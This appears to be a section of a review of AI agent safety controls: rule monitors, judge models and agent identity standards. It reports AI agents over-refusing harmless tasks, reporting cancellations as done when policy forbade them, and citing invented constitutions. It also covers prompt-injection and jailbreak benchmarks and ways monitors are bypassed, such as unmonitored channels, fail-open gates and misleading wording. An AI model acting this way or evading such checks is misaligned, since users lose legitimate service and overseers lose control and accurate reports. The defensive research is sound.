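Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second AI model plays the customer. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 to each set in which the customer tries to obtain something forbidden. They also tested AgentSpec, using rules they wrote themselves. FORGE's tests covered customer service, a group of agents that research drug safety, and AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The table compares agents with and without each monitor.

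| Test | Agent model | Violations | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, retail | Qwen3-32B | 62% → 16% of runs | 26% → 37% | 333 → 409 s |
| Agent-C, retail | Qwen3-32B | 62% → 0% of runs | 26% → 53% | 333 → 480 s |
| FORGE, drug safety | GPT-4.1 | 40 → 0 unauthorised accesses | 15 → 15 of 15 | 59 → 67 s |
| FORGE, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% of attacks succeed | 84% → 63% | 5.9 → 7.7 s |

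The times for AgentSpec and Agent-C are averages over the retail and airline tasks together.

Agent-C had no violations with any of the five models that Kamath and colleagues tried. It is designed never to release a call that breaks a rule, so this result mainly confirms that the program works. The results for unprotected agents are more informative. Unprotected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of ordinary retail runs and 30% of airline runs, and it did what the hostile customer wanted in 5 of the 17 retail attacks.

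The gain in completed tasks is partly due to how Kamath and colleagues define completion, because they count a task only if the agent broke no rules. The gain was also much smaller for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 77% to 80% on the retail tasks and from 42% to 44% on the airline tasks. AgentSpec's results depend on how well a rival team wrote its rules, but with Qwen3-32B it still completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C (39% compared with 36%).

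FORGE's results also varied by model. In airline customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate of three recent commercial models from 75% to 82%. Most of the gain came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which rose from 63% to 78%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 83% to 81%, and the share of tasks it got right in all four attempts fell from 76% to 68%.

AgentDojo shows how much the choice of rules matters when the monitor stays the same. Under a policy that forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time, but the agent completed only 33% of its ordinary tasks. The policy in the table instead checks whether the user asked for each action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. With this policy, the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks, and attacks remained almost as rare. A much simpler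 defence, in which a model picks the permitted tools at the start of the task, let 3.1% of attacks succeed, and the agent completed 73% of its tasks. This defence might be the better choice for an agent that only compares fares.

In the airline tests, FORGE's median verdict took less than a millisecond. Much of the extra time came after a block, when the agent had to read the objection and try something else.

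### Why blocking can raise task success

A monitor that only forbids actions can help an agent complete more tasks, though one would expect it to complete fewer. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They added four small checks, called gates, to an agent running on GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model. Each gate is a short piece of code that reads the proposed call and the database without using an AI model. Over 250 runs, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 750 runs under each condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

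This happens because the airline's cancellation tool checks that a booking exists but not whether the airline's policy allows the cancellation. Suppose a customer with a non-refundable ticket falsely claims that he booked an hour ago. The agent accepts the claim and cancels the booking, the tool reports no error, and the agent tells him that the cancellation went through. The benchmark judges a run by the final state of the database, so this run fails, but nothing in its trace reveals the fault. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the agent's failures were silent in this way. A gate that reads the actual booking time rejects the cancellation, so the database stays correct and the agent can still refuse the request or offer something else.

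Success in a task of this sort mostly means not taking the forbidden action, so blocking that action achieves most of the task. Kang and colleagues' check on booking changes likewise helped only with requests that the agent should refuse. The gains also appeared mainly in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, with success rising from 14% to 33%. On the other 24, success rose from 47% to 52%, which could be due to chance.

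Reliability improved more than the average did. The agent succeeded in all five attempts on 8% of tasks without gates and 26% with them. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also seemed to benefit, improving from 61% to 72%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test and call the result suggestive.

The gates differed greatly in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all of which should have been blocked. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them should have been allowed, so its precision was 5%. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement, but when they removed it from a larger set of five gates, success fell by only 2 points. Removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. The cancellation gate was clearly the best of them, but this is weak evidence that it produced a 12-point gain by itself.

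The gates also failed in other ways. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection without finding a permitted alternative, and failed all five attempts. In the retail domain, a set of gates was redundant because the tools already refuse forbidden calls. Success there fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 runs, largely because a programming error blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the same tasks they wrote them for, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

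They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the explanation that accompanies a block and not from the block itself. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) offers some evidence on this from programming tasks. Agarwal and Jain, who both work at Failproof AI, studied an agent's past failures and wrote 11 rules that intervene at the points where things had gone wrong. Only two of the rules block actions. The rest add a written instruction, such as telling an agent that is about to finish to restart its server so that it keeps running after the session ends.

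On the 14 tasks to which the rules applied, the agent succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the real instructions. It succeeded in 11 with no intervention and in 10 when a sham version interrupted it at the same moments with general advice to review its work. The real version beat the sham by 25 percentage points, but with so few tasks the 95% interval runs from 7 to 46 points, and the main significance test narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.061). If the effect is real, a rejection with an instruction to remove `can_manage_steps` should work better for the passenger's agent than one that reads only "policy violation". The experiment provides little evidence about blocking itself, because the sham version replaced blocks with advice.

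### Limits of explicit rules

A monitor controls only the channels that run through it. FORGE covers the tool calls of several agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests, but code that opens a network connection directly can bypass it. On AgentDojo, the few attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE was not checking. Palumbo and colleagues say an operator can bring another channel under control by wrapping the code that opens it, but this works only for channels the operator knows about. To cover the others, the operator can run the agent on a machine whose only outside connection leads through the monitor, so that a forgotten channel doesn't work.

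If one of Reddy and colleagues' gates crashes, the call it was checking goes ahead. This is sensible in an experiment that tries to avoid false blocks, but a poor choice for medical data.

Harmful actions that no rule covers are a harder problem. For example, the rule about the assistance desk does not stop the agent from giving the sales agent the passenger's home address. The monitor can instead block everything the rules do not expressly allow. FORGE supports this, but the monitor then wrongly blocks every harmless action that the rule-writer forgot to allow.

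Another answer is to make rules easier to write. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and in a test with a small Qwen3 model the translated rules did exactly as well as the handwritten ones. Palumbo and colleagues also use a language model for translation, but they warn that it can leave out a clause or invent one. They therefore check that every requirement in the policy has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. Neither check helps if the policy itself has a gap. Agarwal and Jain's method can find such gaps because it starts from actual failures, but the resulting rule comes too late for anyone those failures harmed, such as a passenger whose diagnosis has already reached the airline.

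Defenders answer the charge of over-blocking by saying that a blocked agent can correct itself. Agents did so in FORGE's drug-safety test, where the monitor blocked 40 requests for data, the agents obtained the missing approvals, and all 15 runs reached the right conclusion. But recovery isn't certain, as the agent that repeatedly ran into the same gate shows, and correction doesn't help when the original call was right, as with the baggage gate. Reddy and colleagues recommend auditing every gate for precision. Before enforcing a new rule, an operator could have the monitor record what it would have blocked and have someone review a sample. This is particularly important for the assistance-desk rule, since almost all its mistakes would affect passengers with medical needs.

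Finally, code cannot evaluate a word like "misleading". Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the proposed call and the current state of the database. Explicit rules can still cover whatever can be checked against a record, such as whether a flight has free seats, and leave the rest to a person or an AI model. In FORGE, a rule can call a language model while it is being evaluated, which is how FORGE recognised the reasons in the reply about Alex's week. The model's answer is then treated as simply true or false, however doubtful the case was. Palumbo and colleagues concede that one cleverly worded mention of a doctor's appointment could get past this check, and that nobody has established how often such checks fail when someone is trying to deceive them.

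## Using a second AI model to judge conduct

Suppose the passenger's agent writes to the airline, "She has to be on the nine o'clock flight, with everything going on at the hospital." This could mislead the airline even if every word is true, for example if she only has a routine check-up there next month. Code can't check whether such a sentence is misleading, so an operator can give the draft to a judge model, a second AI model that checks whether it complies with the rules.

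Without a judge model, the check is usually crude. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that PCAS, a rule monitor by Palumbo and colleagues, searched for hand-picked keywords to check the parts of an airline policy that depend on meaning. A search for "hospital" would block the misleading sentence, but it would also block an honest mention of a hospital appointment.

*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models are suited to judging conduct. They can apply rules in the words an organisation already uses, take the situation into account, and write out their reasons for an auditor. The paper also concedes that they can answer the same question differently on different runs, and that an attacker can manipulate them through the text they read.

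Bandara and colleagues want the agent to use these abilities to judge its own conduct. Before each consequential action, it would consult rules for the whole organisation, the workflow, the agent and the situation, and then proceed, correct itself or refer the matter to a person. They argue that people follow rules more reliably when they have internalised them, and that agents should internalise them too. The analogy is doubtful, since they also say that a language model does not internalise rules and starts afresh from the text it is given. If an instruction hidden in a web page has misled the agent, the same model is a poor choice for detecting the problem.

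Kang and colleagues, who built the workflow graph described earlier, found some evidence against relying on the agent. In one variant, they put the graph into the agent's instructions and removed the separate judge. The agent then did no better at permitted changes than an agent with no help, and in retail the share of tasks it got right in all four attempts fell from 58% to 35%. This suggests that giving an agent the rules is not enough, although the experiment did not test Bandara and colleagues' method.

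### The superego agent

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate judge that applies values chosen by the user. An "inner agent" plans and does the work. The judge, called the superego agent after Freud's term for the conscience, reads each plan before the inner agent carries it out.

The user begins by picking one or more constitutions from a library. Examples include a vegan lifestyle, Jewish dietary law and suitability for schoolchildren. People can publish their own constitutions or copy and adapt someone else's. For each one, the user sets a level of adherence from 1, a gentle suggestion, to 5, an absolute mandate. Beneath them all lies a fixed minimum, the "universal ethical floor", which forbids seriously harmful, unethical or illegal conduct whatever the user has chosen. (Watson is also the lead author of the Value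 Context Protocol, a proposal for declaring such values to other agents.)

The check on a plan has four possible outcomes. If the passenger had chosen a privacy constitution at level 5, they might look like this:

- Allow: the agent plans to send the wheelchair's size and battery type, and goes ahead.
- Block: the agent plans to invent a hospital appointment, which breaks the floor, and has to drop the plan.
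- Modify: the draft includes her diagnosis, and the superego agent suggests a version without it.
- Ask: the airline wants a doctor's letter, and the passenger decides whether to send one.

The last outcome is useful because it returns a hard case to the person whose values are at stake. The adherence scale is less convincing because Watson and colleagues describe levels 3 and 4 in the same words, as strong recommendations, and leave the superego agent to interpret the number. A user who raises the level from 3 to 4 therefore can't know what will change.

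Choosing many constitutions also causes problems. When Watson and colleagues loaded 28 for planning a picnic, the inner agent referred to only a few. It also justified its plan by citing a "Rawlsian" and a "Trauma-Aware" constitution, neither of which existed. The researchers suggest limiting how many can be active at once.

### What the superego tests measured

Watson and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks, HarmBench and AgentHarm. They took the "human jailbreaks" from HarmBench, which are prompts that people wrote to trick a model into giving harmful answers. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks, such as fraud or harassment, for an agent to carry out with tools, and a matching set of harmless tasks.

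| Measure | Inner agent | Alone | With superego |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 12% | about 2% |
| HarmBench, harmful answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| HarmBench, harmful answers | GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.025% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks refused | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 99.4% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0% | 100%, later 96.6% |
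| AgentHarm, harmless tasks refused | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 5% | about 75%, later about 50% |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | about 2.3% | about 52%, later 2.27% |

The headline result is a 98.3% reduction in Gemini 2.5 Flash's average harm score on AgentHarm, from 0.277 to 0.0047. But the same pairing refused at least half of the harmless tasks, and a judge that refused everything would reduce the score by 100%. The result for Claude Sonnet 4 after revision is much better, because the superego added a lot of protection without refusing any more harmless tasks. The 100% result came from an earlier version, which refused many harmless tasks.

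After seeing benchmark results, Watson and colleagues clarified the ethical floor in plain language. For example, they told the superego agent to assume that a user with access to an account is allowed to use it. They say they wrote no rules for particular test questions, but they then reported results on the same benchmark, so performance on new tasks could be worse.

They also dispute some of the benchmark's labels. They reviewed 19 refusals of tasks the benchmark labels harmless, and judged 11 appropriate, three debatable and five mistaken. One of the refused tasks was to download videos and repost them. The designers were judging their own system, but the example is fair.

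All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the baselines are weak evidence about current agents. Watson and colleagues left Claude models out of the HarmBench test because those models already resisted nearly all the prompts, leaving little to improve.

The larger limitation is that both benchmarks measure whether a system refuses harmful requests. Only the ethical floor was active in these tests, so they provide no evidence on whether the superego agent applies Jewish dietary law correctly, or whether level 5 is stricter than level 2. Watson and colleagues planned experiments on such questions, including one with a shopping agent for someone with a nut allergy, but reported no results from them. The benchmarks also wouldn't cover the rebooking, because the passenger's request is harmless and any wrong would be in how her agent carries it out.

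### Turning written policy into code or weighted rules

A judge model can also translate a written policy into code that checks an agent's actions. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model in two steps. The model first reads the safety rules and the record of the agent's proposed action, and writes a plan for checking the action against the rules. It then turns the plan into code, which the system runs to get a verdict. In both steps, the system gives the model similar cases from a memory of earlier checks.

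GuardAgent reached over 98% accuracy on a test of hospital access rules and over 83% on a test of web agents. In the hospital test, it has to decide, for instance, whether an administrator may see the diagnosis database. The web test has six rules, one of which stops anyone under 18 from booking a hotel. Code can check all of these rules, so the tests measure how well a model writes that code rather than how well it judges whether a message is misleading.

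Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, do more of the translation in advance. Their system extracts rules from documents such as the EU's AI Act or a company handbook, splits vague ones into conditions that it can observe, merges duplicates and groups the rules by the action they govern. Each rule gets a weight, learned from real or simulated data. When the agent proposes an action, the system establishes the relevant facts and compares acting with not acting. For a single action, the probability assigned to acting is

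P(act) = eˢ / (eˢ + eⁿ)

where s is the total weight of the rules that acting satisfies and n is the total for not acting. The action goes ahead if P(act) − P(not act) is at least a threshold ε, which the operator sets higher for more critical uses.

Suppose the airline's sales agent asks why the passenger needs an aisle seat. A rule against giving health details to sales staff has weight 3, and a rule to answer the airline's questions has weight 1. Answering satisfies only the second, so s = 1 and n = 3. The probability of acting is 0.12 and the difference is −0.76, which is below a threshold of zero, so the system blocks the answer.

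Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and treating them all as absolute would block too many harmless actions. The drawback is that several minor rules can together outweigh an important one. If three more rules of weight 1 favoured answering, s would be 4, the difference would be +0.46, and the health details would be disclosed. A disclosure rule that should never be overridden needs a very large weight or a separate monitor that enforces it absolutely.

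On its own benchmark of attacks on web agents, ShieldAgent caught 90.1% of rule violations and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless cases.

### Following the whole conversation

Whether an action complies with policy can depend on something said much earlier in the conversation. *PolicyGuard*, from the same team as Kang and colleagues' workflow system, checks each proposed change to a customer's record against the full conversation. The judge model also receives the original policy and a checklist that a language model wrote beforehand for the tool being used. If it blocks the change, it reports the missing step, such as confirming the customer's identity.

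The airline tests described earlier included PolicyGuard, which checked booking changes, and PolicyGuide, the workflow system. In further tests by Kang and colleagues, simulated customers made persuasive false claims about what they were entitled to. They got a forbidden change in 20% of attempts against an unguarded agent, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

One evaluation of PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide measured how often telecom agents reached the right outcome while following the required order of steps. An unguarded agent did both in 17.5% of runs, an agent with PolicyGuard in 13.1%, and an agent with PolicyGuide in 56.2%. The advantage of guiding the whole workflow, as PolicyGuide does, can disappear with a stronger agent. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four attempts on 72% of tasks without a guard system and on 78% with either one.

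Kang and colleagues call PolicyGuide "a probabilistic aid for policy adherence, not a guarantee", and say it should not be the only control on high-stakes actions. If the judge crashes, the agent continues without it, as also happens when one of Reddy and colleagues' gates fails.

### Judges that repeat the same mistake

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how far a judge model's verdict can substitute for ground truth. Im ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations with agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and evaluated the conversations in several ways. Native scoring compares the final database with the benchmark's correct answer. A judge model reads the conversation and the tool calls. A "boundary" check, which uses no AI model, compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

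The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It was consistently lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring marked as failures. In a typical case, the agent cancelled a booking against policy, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations by hand. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 in which it had done everything right. With the full conversation to read, the judges performed as follows:

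| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a 2026 reasoning model, so a newer judge does help. But when given the policy, it marked nearly three-quarters of the correct conversations as failing. Eleven forbidden changes is a small sample, but the difference between passing and failing 40 correct conversations is too large to be due to chance.

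The boundary check did well partly because it used the benchmark's information about whether each task called for a change. A real airline would have to specify this for every type of request. The check also can't verify that an expected change was the right one. Of 53 conversations in which the agent made the wrong decision about a change, the check missed 29, mostly because the agent changed the record at the wrong time or in the wrong way.

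Im also tested judges as gates that check each change before it takes effect. A GPT-4.1 mini verifier examined the evidence for the change, sent any objections back to the agent, and in the strictest setting ended the conversation if the agent could not resolve them. Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. The gates had no statistically significant effect in either domain. The strongest tendency was toward harm, with GPT-4.1 in retail, where 17 outcomes were right without gates and wrong with them, and only four changed the other way.

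The traces suggest that cutting messages short contributed to this result. To save space, the verifier received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, the order's status began at character 950, so the verifier could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. Im did not fix this and rerun the test, so nobody knows how much of the result it explains. By contrast, Reddy and colleagues' more successful gates read the database directly.

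People also found it hard to judge compliance with the policy. The two annotators agreed on 65% of conversations at first and 74% after discussing their criteria. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was still only 0.31. A rule that called every conversation compliant matched their final labels better than any of the four main evaluators did. Even with an airline's written policy in front of them, two colleagues disagreed this often, so an AI judge's verdict on whether a sentence is misleading needs at least as much caution.

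### Leaving the facts to code

These results support giving a judge only the questions that code cannot answer. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which shares its title with Bandara and colleagues' paper, describes a system that does this, called JevAct, one of whose designers works at IBM. A language model turns the policy into code and a list of yes-or-no questions. For a cancellation, the code checks dates and amounts against the records, while a judge answers questions such as whether the customer asked to cancel. The judge is a small model that returns a probability for each answer without writing text.

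On the airline tasks, the full system raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 50% to 72%. Code alone raised it to 68%, and the judge's questions alone to 57%. GPT-4.1 attempted each of the 50 tasks only once, so the gap between 68% and 72% is two tasks. Sending every change back once, right or wrong, produced no gain. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, random objections helped as much as the judge's, so some of the benefit attributed to a judge may come from making the agent think again.

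JevAct's tests include recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 82.5% of telecom tasks in all three attempts with the system, up from 74.6% without it. The seven other agents also improved in telecom, but the telecom gain disappeared when a different AI model played the customer. In the airline tests, four of six agents solved more tasks in all three attempts, and two solved fewer. In a sample of 101 incorrect changes, 42 violated nothing that the system's questions checked, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not what the customer had asked for.

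### False alarms when violations are rare

GuardAgent's two tests contain roughly equal numbers of permitted and forbidden actions. In real use, most actions are probably harmless, so a much larger share of alarms would probably be false.

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are violations. A judge that catches 90% of violations raises 900 correct alarms and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless actions, it raises 9,990 false alarms. That makes 10,890 alarms, of which only 8.3% are right. In general, if violations make up a share v of actions, the judge catches a share c of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

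cv / (cv + f(1 − v))

The same judge's alarms would be right 99% of the time on a test in which half the actions were violations. At the rates Chen and colleagues report for ShieldAgent, a million actions would produce about 48,900 alarms, and fewer than 2% would be right. A judge that catches 90% of violations would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.09% of harmless actions for half of its alarms to be right.

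A person who spent three minutes on each of the 10,890 alarms would need about 545 hours, and would probably start to dismiss them. One remedy is to act only when the judge is confident. JevAct counts a "no" against the agent only if the judge puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less. It also drops any question that leads the judge to object confidently to more than 10% of a tool's trial calls. These rules reduce false alarms but let more doubtful cases through.

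A second remedy is to return the action to the agent with an objection instead of involving a person, which makes false alarms less disruptive. JevAct allows two such revisions of a database change, then lets the next attempt through unchecked. For the passenger's medical details, the system should instead block that last attempt or ask her.

A third option is to have a second judge check the alarms. If its error rates match the first judge's but its errors are independent, it confirms 810 of the 900 correct alarms and only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones. Of the confirmed alarms, 89% are then correct, but the two judges together miss 190 violations instead of the 100 missed by the first alone. If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it adds nothing, because it confirms all 10,890 alarms.

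### Similar models and different wordings

Whether judges make independent mistakes matters in practice, but there is little evidence about it. *Think Before You Act*, the JevAct paper, cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) in which a fixed-choice judge and ordinary language models made overlapping errors. Those judges assessed finished work, not actions about to take effect. The overlap suggests that using a different kind of model is not enough to get an independent opinion.

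A judge may also miss the same problems as the agent it checks. If both classify "everything going on at the hospital" as harmless, the agent sends the message. Im's agents and judges were all OpenAI models, and Kang and colleagues always paired an agent with a judge from the same model family, so neither study can separate the effect of shared blind spots from ordinary leniency.

In JevAct's airline tests, a GPT-4.1 agent succeeded in 67% of runs when GPT-4.1 also answered the judge's questions and 72% when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A Haiku agent succeeded in 65% with Haiku as judge and 66% with GPT-4.1. Both agents did better with the other model as judge, which fits the worry that an agent and judge built on the same model share blind spots. But with 150 runs per pairing, differences this small could easily be chance. An operator can test for shared blind spots directly by planting known violations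 and counting how many both models miss.

Judges are also sensitive to wording. A few clarifications to the superego agent's constitution cut its refusals of harmless tasks from about half to 2%, and adding a policy document made GPT-5.6 Sol far stricter. Repeating a request can also change the verdict. Watson and colleagues planted an instruction in a constitution to answer requests on a certain topic with a poem about trees. The superego agent obeyed at first but refused after several attempts, until they changed the ethical floor to permit it. They see this suspicion as promising, but it makes the check harder to predict or audit, because the same request can get different verdicts depending on what came before.

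None of these tests measured whether a judge gives the same moral verdict when a message is reworded, translated or set in another culture. Kang and colleagues' customer-service tasks are all in English. One of GuardAgent's six web rules forbids unvaccinated people from booking a flight, which shows how much a rule can depend on time and place. Selectable constitutions are meant to allow for such differences, but a vegan or religious constitution helps only if the judge interprets it as the people who live by it would. To test this, a developer would have to ask those people to label a set of plans, including some they disagree about, and compare the judge's verdicts with their labels in several languages and wordings.

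### Cost and delay

A judge adds at least one model call to the agent's work. Kang and colleagues put the cost of PolicyGuide at about $0.40 per conversation. JevAct's small judge cost less than $0.002 per airline task, while GPT-4.1 answering the same questions cost about $0.02. The JevAct and PolicyGuide costs are only roughly comparable, since PolicyGuide's judge rereads the conversation at every turn and does more.

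Designers save money and time mainly by checking less. JevAct calls its judge only when the agent is about to change a record or give up on a task. ShieldAgent examines only the rules for the action at hand, and its developers, Chen and colleagues, report that this design cut running time by 58% and queries to commercial models by 65%. Watson and colleagues suggest using a small, fast model for obvious cases and a more thorough check for doubtful ones.

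The passenger's agent can save less, because the disclosure rule makes every message to the airline a consequential action, so the judge has to read them all. The judge may also need her medical details to recognise when a message hints at them. If another company runs the judge model, sending it the draft is itself a disclosure, and her travel company has to apply the same limits on access and storage to the judge's logs as to her medical file.

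## Establishing who an agent is and whom it acts for

The airline still has to decide whether to act on messages from the travel company's agent, even if the company has checked them carefully. Before changing the booking, the airline needs to know which agent sent the request, who gave the order and what the agent is authorized to do.

### What an API key proves

Many agents identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) cites a vendor's survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders, in which 46% still used shared API keys for their agents. A matching key proves only that the sender has it, so a thief with a copy would also pass the check. People often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute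 of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Biometric Update's *Indicio* (2026) reports a hypothetical case from a webinar by Indicio, which sells identity software. Sarah gives her household's AI assistant the login to her frequent-flyer account so that it can watch fares, and it redeems 120,000 of her miles. The airline can't tell whether her husband asked for a flight or an intruder took over the account. Giving the assistant its own key would show which agent acted, but not who gave the order. Real airlines have responded to this uncertainty in opposite ways. United said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised outside agents, while Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible.

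Token theft is the easiest part to fix. A standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the sender to also sign each request with a private key, so a stolen access token is useless by itself. But the airline still can't tell from the signature whether the passenger ordered the change or what she allowed.

### A handshake between two agents

The passenger's agent could supply the missing evidence before it makes its request. The first four steps below follow the procedure in *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which checks whether a credential has expired but not whether anyone has revoked it. The last three steps add the passenger's authority.

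1. The passenger's agent sends its identifier, which the airline's agent uses to look up the matching public key.
2. The airline's agent replies with a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
3. The passenger's agent signs the nonce and its credentials with its private key. The airline's agent tests the signature with the public key. A recording of an earlier handshake fails because it contains a different nonce.
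4. The airline's agent examines the credentials, one of which might state that the agent belongs to the travel company. It checks that it accepts the issuer, that the issuer's signature is valid, that the credential is about this agent and that it has not expired.
5. The passenger's agent presents a delegation that the passenger has signed.
6. The airline's agent checks that nobody has revoked the credential or the delegation, for example by consulting a status list that the issuer publishes.
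7. It compares the request with the delegation and refuses anything outside it.

The delegation might contain the following:

```
from        the passenger
to          the travel company's agent
may         change booking K7Q2M to a flight on 14 or 15 May
            pay a fare difference of up to €80
            disclose chair size, battery type, ability to manage steps
expires     14 May, 12:00
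pass on     yes, at most twice, with no wider limits
```

Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* (2026) describes a list similar to these fields, which Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank gave in a webinar on government services. She also separates the person the agent acts for from the person who granted the authority, which would matter if a carer arranged the passenger's flight. Eichholtzer rated existing infrastructure as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action and partial at establishing whom an agent acts for. Infrastructure for confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built".

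The airline also needs evidence that the key used to sign the delegation belongs to the passenger on the booking. She could log in to her airline account once and register the key, or show a credential from her bank or government. The airline's agent must then give the passenger's agent the same assurance about itself.

### Extending OAuth and workload identities

Developers can build this handshake by extending standards that companies already use. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing her password. She logs in to an authorisation server and approves the request, and the server issues the program a token that specifies what it can access and for how long. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement about who logged in. SPIFFE identifies running programs, which it calls workloads. Software with access to a company's servers verifies which program is running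 and gives it a short-lived identity document, so the program doesn't need a permanent key.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) take this approach in NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They consider OAuth for permissions, OpenID Connect for login information, SPIFFE for the agent program's own identity, MCP for access to tools, and SCIM for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. They also consider Next Generation Access Control, which represents access rules as a graph of users, objects and attributes, and has delegation built in.

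The concept paper asks for public comment on the hardest questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how it might convey its intent. It focuses on agents within an enterprise and at first leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources", such as the passenger's agent when it contacts an airline that has never dealt with it. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that NIST has since decided to look at consumer uses too, and that more respondents favoured evolving the existing standards than a revolutionary change.

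*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends that agents stop impersonating their users. When an agent uses the passenger's login, the airline often can't tell from its log which of them acted. An "on-behalf-of" token identifies both, with the passenger in a field called `sub` (subject) and the agent in one called `act` (actor). *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes further standard fields for the agent's identity and the chain of delegations behind it. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, could limit a token to one booking and €80, whereas an ordinary token might allow the agent to "manage bookings".

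South finds that OAuth works well for agents within a single trust domain, such as one company with one identity provider, but has significant gaps between organisations. SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the servers, and the airline does not know or control the travel company's machines. MCP's early approach to programs connecting to a server for the first time was to let any of them register automatically, which leaves the server's operator unable to trace clients to a responsible person or company.

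These gaps are manageable for a travel company that has contracts with thirty airlines, since each airline can agree to accept tokens from the company's authorisation server. They are a much bigger problem when the agent tries to book with an airline it has just discovered.

### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

Agents that are strangers to each other can instead use decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which an agent's operator can create without applying to a central registry. The identifier leads to a short document that lists the agent's public keys and is often stored on a ledger that several organisations maintain together. Only the holder of the right private key can change the document, and the holder can replace an old key without changing the identifier.

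The agent also stores credentials in a standard format, called verifiable credentials, and presents them when needed. The airline can check the signatures without contacting the issuers. By contrast, a company that ran a central list of approved agents would see every booking and could charge for every check, according to Biometric Update's report on Indicio's webinar.

Anyone can create a DID, so the airline cannot tell from the identifier who is behind it and has to rely on the issuers of the credentials. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open how to identify trustworthy issuers, but suggest adapting eIDAS, an EU regulation that already provides for lists of trusted issuers for people and organisations.

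Their 2025 prototype had two security domains with two agents each. In each domain, one agent issued credentials to the other, and the two recipients then authenticated each other across the domain boundary over A2A. Ordinary code did the signing and verification, but a language model following written instructions determined what to send and when.

GPT-4.1 completed the cross-domain authentication in nearly every run. It also did well at issuing credentials in one domain, but it often failed to finish in the other, even though the instructions were almost identical. This was partly because of how the software connected the models to their tools. Some agents lost data they had received or waited indefinitely for more. In several runs, a model misspelled or dropped a field while copying a credential, which made the signature invalid. These errors were inconvenient but safe, because the signature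 check rejected the altered credentials.

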